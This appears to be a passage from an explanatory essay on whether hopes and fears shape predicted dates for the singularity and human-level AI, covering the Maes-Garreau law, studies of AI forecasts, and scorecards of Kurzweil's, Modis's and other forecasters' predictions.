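Hinton may have got a better hearing than Kurzweil because of his reputation, because he was warning people instead of promising them eternal life, or because doubters could try a chatbot themselves. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing different readers the same argument under different names. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on the singularity.

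The closest evidence about AI is a small 2022 study in which Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 machine-learning researchers several essays on the dangers of AI. The researchers tended to prefer essays by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones. But the essays differed in content and style as well as authorship, so the researchers may simply have preferred technical writing.

A much older experiment, run around 1950 by the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, did keep the text the same. Yale students read articles on questions of the day, with a trustworthy source named on some copies and an untrustworthy one on others. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. A net 36 per cent of readers moved towards its conclusion when it carried Robert Oppenheimer's name, but the net change was zero when it was credited to the Soviet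 newspaper *Pravda*. Yet on another forecast, whether television would close cinemas, an article persuaded slightly more students when it was credited to a gossip columnist than when it was credited to *Fortune* magazine.

Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost most of their advantage. Students had become less convinced by those sources' arguments and more convinced by the others', apparently because they remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the names. Readers of the 2009 profiles may have forgotten the cat statues in the same way. But the students saw each name only once, whereas almost every article about the singularity reminded readers of Kurzweil for years.

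## Whether hopes and fears set the predicted dates

Glenn Zorpette's main objection, in *IEEE Spectrum*, was that believers expect the singularity to come just in time to save them. This is one of the few testable psychological claims about the singularity. He gave no figures, but others have collected some.

### The Maes-Garreau law

The suspicion that people's hopes set the dates they predict goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers, and in 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to Rodney Brooks, she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted such copying, plotted their dates against the years they would turn seventy, and found that the years matched for every person. Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data, so nobody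 can check how many people she included or how close the matches were.

The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope in forecasts about other technologies. Kevin Kelly named a law after the two of them in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007): "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point." The point is the latest date on which a prediction can come true in the predictor's lifetime.

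Kelly and a researcher also gathered all the dated predictions of the singularity they could find. Half of them placed it within the forecaster's lifetime, but only on the assumption that the forecaster would live to 100. This is weak support, since half is not "most" and very few people live that long.

Kelly's wording is also much easier to satisfy than Maes's finding. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 can predict any date in the next fifty years and fit Kelly's version, whatever the motive. Maes had claimed that predicted dates cluster just before the forecaster's expected death. If she was right, the gap between the two should be close to zero at every age, so older people should expect the technology sooner.

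| Forecaster's age | Forecast if hope sets the date (death expected at 80) | Forecast if everyone honestly expects AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 50 years away | 30 years away, 20 years before death |
| 50 | About 30 years away | 30 years away, at about the time of death |
| 70 | About 10 years away | 30 years away, 20 years after death |

A sample made up only of 50-year-olds would therefore be useless, because both explanations give the same date.

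Kelly offered another explanation that doesn't involve a fear of death. People find it hard to imagine the world after their death, so they tend to picture a future within their own lifetimes. Even a clear cluster of predicted dates would not prove that wishes had caused it.

### Testing the law

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested Maes's stronger claim. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

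For 55 of the predictions, he and Kaj Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12, or 22 per cent, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before that death to thirty years after, about nine would have fallen within five years of it by chance.

The data didn't support Kelly's looser version either. In a simpler count of the same database, which assumed everyone lives to 80, AI was due within the forecaster's lifetime in 31 of 65 predictions. The figure fell to 19 of 46 when only each person's earliest prediction was counted.

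AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a later attempt with cleaner data. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI was −0.017. A correlation of −1 would mean that the wait shrank in a straight line as age rose, and 0 would mean no linear trend, so age explained almost none of the variation.

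With so few forecasts, a true correlation of about −0.26 could still have produced this result by chance. But even that correlation would explain only about 7 per cent of the variation, far less than one would expect if hope of rescue determined the dates.

A better defence of the law is that these studies looked at the wrong event, since human-level AI would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably fails for human-level AI but may hold for uploading or the singularity. One of Kurzweil's forecasts concerns an event that could extend his own life. A heading in his latest book, quoted by Sarosiek (2025), reads "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030". Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy every year. Kurzweil will turn 82 in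 2030. One case doesn't establish a law, however, and nobody seems to have repeated Maes's study with a proper sample of such forecasts.

Hope of rescue also can't explain why some people who dread the singularity expect it soon. Yudkowsky was a teenager looking forward to the singularity when he predicted in 1996 that it would come in 2021. After he came to dread it, he still thought it might come soon. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton thinks mood divides optimists from pessimists about AI, and that he attributes his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed". Mood could well affect what someone expects AI to do, but it is less clear why it would affect when they expect it. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, which would test for wishful thinking more directly than looking at their ages.

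### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years off. Of the 95 dates, 34 were between 16 and 25 years ahead. Such a date makes a researcher's current work sound important, and the researcher will probably have retired before anyone can show that the date was wrong. If this is why people choose it, their motive is professional self-interest, not survival. But an honest forecaster who thought a few large problems remained might choose the same date, so the pattern is only weak evidence of any motive.

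Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper became better known for its claim that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this claim came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Good, Moravec, Brooks and Kurzweil had therefore each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then compared four groups of people instead.

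| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. People who work on general AI may know more about it than others do, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it would soon succeed. A collection of published forecasts can also look too hopeful, even if every forecaster is honest. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because those with startling opinions are keener to announce them.

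Armstrong and Sotala also give a reason for bad forecasts that doesn't require a hidden motive. Experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who forecasts AI thirty years ahead gets no such feedback. People can often estimate how long a lot of routine work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

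### How the famous dates have done

The table includes Henry Adams because his first choice of date was 1921. It gives the age each forecaster reached, or would have reached, in the year they named.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Age | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Thought reaches its limit in 1921 | 83 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not by 2000 | 84 | Did not happen |
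| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power by 2010 | 62 | Early, by his own estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | The singularity comes between 2005 and 2030 | 61–86 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity comes in 2021 | 42 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1999 | Machines reach human intelligence by about 2040 | 92 | Still open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines reach human intelligence by 2029 | 81 | Still open, though machines have passed short Turing tests |
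| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity comes in 2045 | 97 | Still open |

Eight forecasts chosen for their fame are weak evidence, but the forecasters' ages at their predicted dates are spread widely, from 42 to 97. Hope of rescue from death is also a poor explanation for several of the forecasts, since Good did not promise immortality and Vinge feared what he predicted.

Good's failed forecast is only slight evidence against his judgement, since a forecaster who gives many events a 60 per cent chance should be wrong about four times in ten. However, Armstrong and Sotala list an earlier forecast of Good's, from 1962, among those based only on the author's feelings, along with one of Armstrong's own.

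Moravec's first forecast shows how a trend can continue without bringing the expected result. In 1988 he estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion calculations per second. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, was performing about 36 trillion by 2002, eight years before his deadline. Moravec had been right about the hardware, and if anything too cautious, but the computer couldn't hold a conversation, although it modelled the climate well.

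Vinge's predictions have held up reasonably well so far. The singularity did not come before 2005, and his later limit is still four years away. But he also predicted that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that period ended in March 2023. GPT-4 came out that month and was not superhuman at most things. His defenders could reply that the means already existed and only needed more computing power, but nobody can confirm this until such a machine exists.

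Whether Kurzweil was right about 2029 may depend on which version of his forecast people use. If a five-minute Turing test is enough, machines passed it four years early. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a much harder test with two-hour interviews. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes an even stricter forecast, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

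Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 for 27 years, so he can't have been following the rule that AI is always twenty years away. His hope of survival could still have influenced the date, since the year in which he could expect to die has not moved much either.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has also made hundreds of forecasts with nearer dates. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and other years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct" because he thought they were only a few years away. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he had earlier counted the predictions as 108 and put 102 in those two categories.

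Some of his marks depend on a generous reading. He defended his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. In other cases he fairly held critics to his exact words. He had said that displays projecting images onto the eye would exist, not that they would be common, and a few companies did make them.

Other people gave Kurzweil much lower marks. Armstrong recruited volunteers online to grade 172 separate statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, and *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results. A companion post explains that 18 people offered to help and nine did so, each working through the list in a different random order. A second group, recruited through another website, graded more harshly. Armstrong later organised a similar exercise for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's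 Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages.

| Who graded | Year | Statements | Right or mostly right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | About 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | About 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

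Most of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers must come from how people read the predictions, or from what they knew about the technology of 2009. The different ways of dividing up the book can't account for it, because even if the 25 extra statements were all false, the 127 that Kurzweil considered right would still be 74 per cent of the total. *The New Atlantis* reported that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also found most of the predictions wrong.

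None of these scores measures skill directly. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how obvious a prediction was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would count as true. In the earlier exercise, one volunteer marked the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys as false, and the prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional as true. Many of the predictions were much bolder than that, and nobody knows how well an ordinary, well-informed person would have done in 1999.

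The results allow a rough check for wishful thinking. If fear of death had distorted Kurzweil's judgement, his forecasts about health should have been unusually bad. One was, as he expected average lifespans of more than 100 by 2019, when the latest figure for the United States was 78.9, according to *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019). But he did just as badly on virtual reality, which has no bearing on how long people live. He expected phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images so realistic that people could think the caller was in the room.

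One reader of the gradings thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. His predictions that most meetings and most teaching would be remote were wrong in 2019, but arguably came true the next year, when a pandemic made people use technology they had had for years. He seems to have been too optimistic about how quickly people would adopt many kinds of inventions, and a fear of death explains only a few of his mistakes.

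### The sceptics' forecasts

Sceptics are harder to judge because they seldom give dates. Theodore Modis does, and his record is mixed too. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he wrote that the rush to the internet was over for the time being and that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population. He predicted that use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 to 33 per cent in ten years.

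About 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet. Some surveys report 96 per cent, but they cover only adults, whereas Modis was writing about the whole population. Adults make up about 78 per cent of Americans, so even if no children went online, 96 per cent of adults would be about 75 per cent of the population, which is still above his ceiling. Worldwide, about 76 per cent of people use the internet, which would be impossible if use outside America and Europe had stayed near 33 per cent.

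Modis allowed for a new S-curve after about a decade of slow growth, so a high figure in 2026 does not strictly contradict him. But allowing for one makes his ceiling much less useful. If another S-curve can follow, growth can continue as Kurzweil expects, and a forecaster who sees one curve flatten still doesn't know how far the next will go.

Modis was also wrong about computer chips. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise by less than a factor of eight before it levelled off. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about 3.1 billion, which implies a limit of roughly 25 billion, but Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor released in 2023, has 92 billion. His forecast for AIDS was more accurate. Using data up to 1988, when many people feared far worse, he predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 per cent of American deaths, and it did so by about 1995.

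Modis's most ambitious forecast is about the great milestones of history, the last of which he dated to 1995, when the internet was spreading and biologists were sequencing the human genome. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2020), he pointed out that an exponential trend implied further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His logistic curve put the next one in about 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he accepted that AI had become a milestone in 2023. This was ten years earlier than his curve predicted and fifteen years later than the exponential trend predicted, so his forecast was slightly closer.

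But Modis also decided which milestones counted. Someone who included the smartphone, which took off after 2007, and the gene-editing method CRISPR, which dates from 2012, might say that the exponential had done better. Modis tried to make the choice less personal by emailing more than 100 Nobel laureates, and he reports suggestions from two. He also added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them.

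Modis now expects the next comparable milestone in 2050–2052, and thinks the complexity of human life has reached its peak. He writes that the baby boomers, whose births he dates from 1934 to 1972, will have witnessed more complexity than anyone before or after them. Modis, born in 1943, is one of them. Accusing him of placing his own generation at the peak of history would not refute his curve, just as the Maes-Garreau law does not refute Kurzweil's.

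Other sceptics have been too confident about how long an advance would take. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at the board game Go. A program beat one of the world's best players 19 years later. The astronomer Clifford Stoll was more careful in a 1995 passage preserved by Elon University. He noted that the internet was doubling every year and said it could not keep doing so, because everyone on Earth would then be connected in 2003. He was right, but the internet kept growing, and most people are now online.

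Brooks's scepticism is unusually easy to check because *Predictions Scorecard* lists his dated forecasts, which he colours in as their outcomes become clear. Green means he was exactly right, red that he was too pessimistic about the technology, and blue that he was too optimistic. If most of a sceptic's mistakes turn out red, readers have evidence of bias without guessing at anyone's psychology.

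### What a track record is worth

A forecaster's record matters most when readers have to rely on the forecaster's judgement. Someone who knew only that Kurzweil had made a new twenty-year forecast might give it about a one in four chance, based on the marks others gave his predictions for 2019. Based on the marks he gave himself, it would seem almost certain. His record on similar questions would be a better guide, since he has been much more reliable about the price of computing than about medicine.

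Anyone can check the number of doublings behind the date of 2045, and Kurzweil's mistake about life expectancy doesn't change that number. Modis's failed forecast of internet use is a reason to doubt that he can tell where a ceiling is, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling. Good was wrong about when people would build an ultraintelligent machine. Nobody had built one by 2000, so his mistake is no evidence about what would happen after somebody did.

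Armstrong and Sotala recommend hiding the author's name when judging forecasts by people without relevant expertise. If that isn't possible, readers can ask whether the forecast would be more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber.
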